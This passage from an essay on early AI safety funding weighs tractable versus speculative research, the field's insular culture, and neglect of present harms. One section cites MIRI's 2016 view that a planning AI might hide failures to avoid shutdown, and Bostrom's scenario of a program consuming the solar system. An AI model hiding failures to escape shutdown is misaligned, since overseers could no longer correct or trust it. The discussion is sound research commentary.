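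The defense of favoring tractable problems is fairly strong, because the field had few trained people and a poor reputation among machine learning researchers. The defense of favoring accident problems is weaker, because students could have learned just as much from studying attacks on classifiers or the behavior of trading programs, and both subjects allowed quick experiments.

### The MIRI researchers' objection

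MIRI's staff doubted that experiments on weak systems would reveal the most dangerous problems. They wrote in a 2016 workshop description that a system able to plan might have an incentive to hide failures that would lead people to shut it down. An image classifier has no such incentive, so researchers could not learn about this problem by testing classifiers.

Nick Bostrom's example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, also shows how a flawed goal becomes more dangerous in a more powerful program. A weak program told to settle the hypothesis would run for a while and fail. In Bostrom's scenario, an extremely powerful program with the same goal turns the solar system into computers to continue the search.

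Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the accident agenda, acknowledged part of this problem. Open Philanthropy quotes him on why AI may be harder to control than a bridge. An engineer can check a bridge against a few properties, such as strength, but an AI system may have far more possible behaviors and may learn too quickly for ordinary trial and error. Steinhardt still chose to study problems that researchers could test immediately.

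The disagreement is therefore about how suddenly dangerous behavior will appear. If it develops gradually, researchers can find a mild form, fix it and watch for the next one, but if it first appears in a system already too powerful to correct, they need a theory in advance. MIRI's objection is a good reason to keep funding some speculative work, and Open Philanthropy accepted that much. It is a weaker reason to fund MIRI's own theories, which might not describe the first dangerous systems either.

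### A small community of experts

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues focus on how a group comes to agree on which problems are important. They studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. A student might find the subject through a university group, choose a career on its members' advice and read research on the forums they use, then take the same ideas into a company or government. The group's moral convictions and its factual claims can become hard to separate.

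*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) infers from this study that a narrow range of ideas and too much reliance on trust and reputation are dangers. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to find flaws in their systems, so that outsiders can check the claims. This could expose a bad experiment, but it would not help a funder notice a risk that nobody in the group had proposed to study.

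Open Philanthropy's reliance on a few friends as advisors fits this criticism well. But the group's views varied. The 2015 panel funded both MIRI and a critic of its methods, and MIRI's harshest reviews came from advisors who shared its concern about advanced AI. Ahmed and colleagues also describe a community that had grown much larger by 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it. Their account is less reliable for the 2015 competition, whose outside reviewers were mostly professors.

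According to Transformer, safety researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits by building their own intellectual community outside universities, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. If that is right, the early funders' use of professors and peer review guarded against insularity, even though it made speculative work harder to fund.

### Should donors have paid for present harms?

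Researchers in AI ethics often want more attention for well-documented harms that people already suffer, which is a separate complaint from the one about misuse and structural risk. If a company trains a hiring program on its past decisions and the program learns to reject qualified women, the harm is an accident because nobody intended it, and computer scientists can measure it and try to reduce it. A preference for tractable accidents should have favored such work, yet none of the 37 awards in 2015 was mainly about discrimination.

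The institute could have funded a study of hiring software, because its eligibility rule covered any project that aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, even if the topic was not on its list. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a similarly broad definition, under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The paper argues that safety researchers and organizations often talk about the field in ways that conflict with this definition. Similarly, the institute's priority in 2015 for research relevant to far more capable AI put a study of hiring software at a disadvantage unless the applicant could connect it to the long term.

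The program did support technical work on some present-day concerns. Its publications include two papers on differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what a result reveals about any one person in the data. A researcher who wanted to interview people under surveillance, or help them challenge a decision, would have had more trouble getting funded.

The case for funding research on AI's present harms is that the victims are real and researchers can check whether a remedy works. The donors' best reply is that other people were more likely to fund such work, while almost nobody was funding research on advanced AI. The later growth of AI ethics research partly supports this reply. Two major AI ethics conferences began in 2018 and had published 1,770 papers by July 2025, about as many as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected for AI safety. But the number of papers does not show whether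 people already harmed by AI received any help, or what ethics researchers could have done with more money in 2015.
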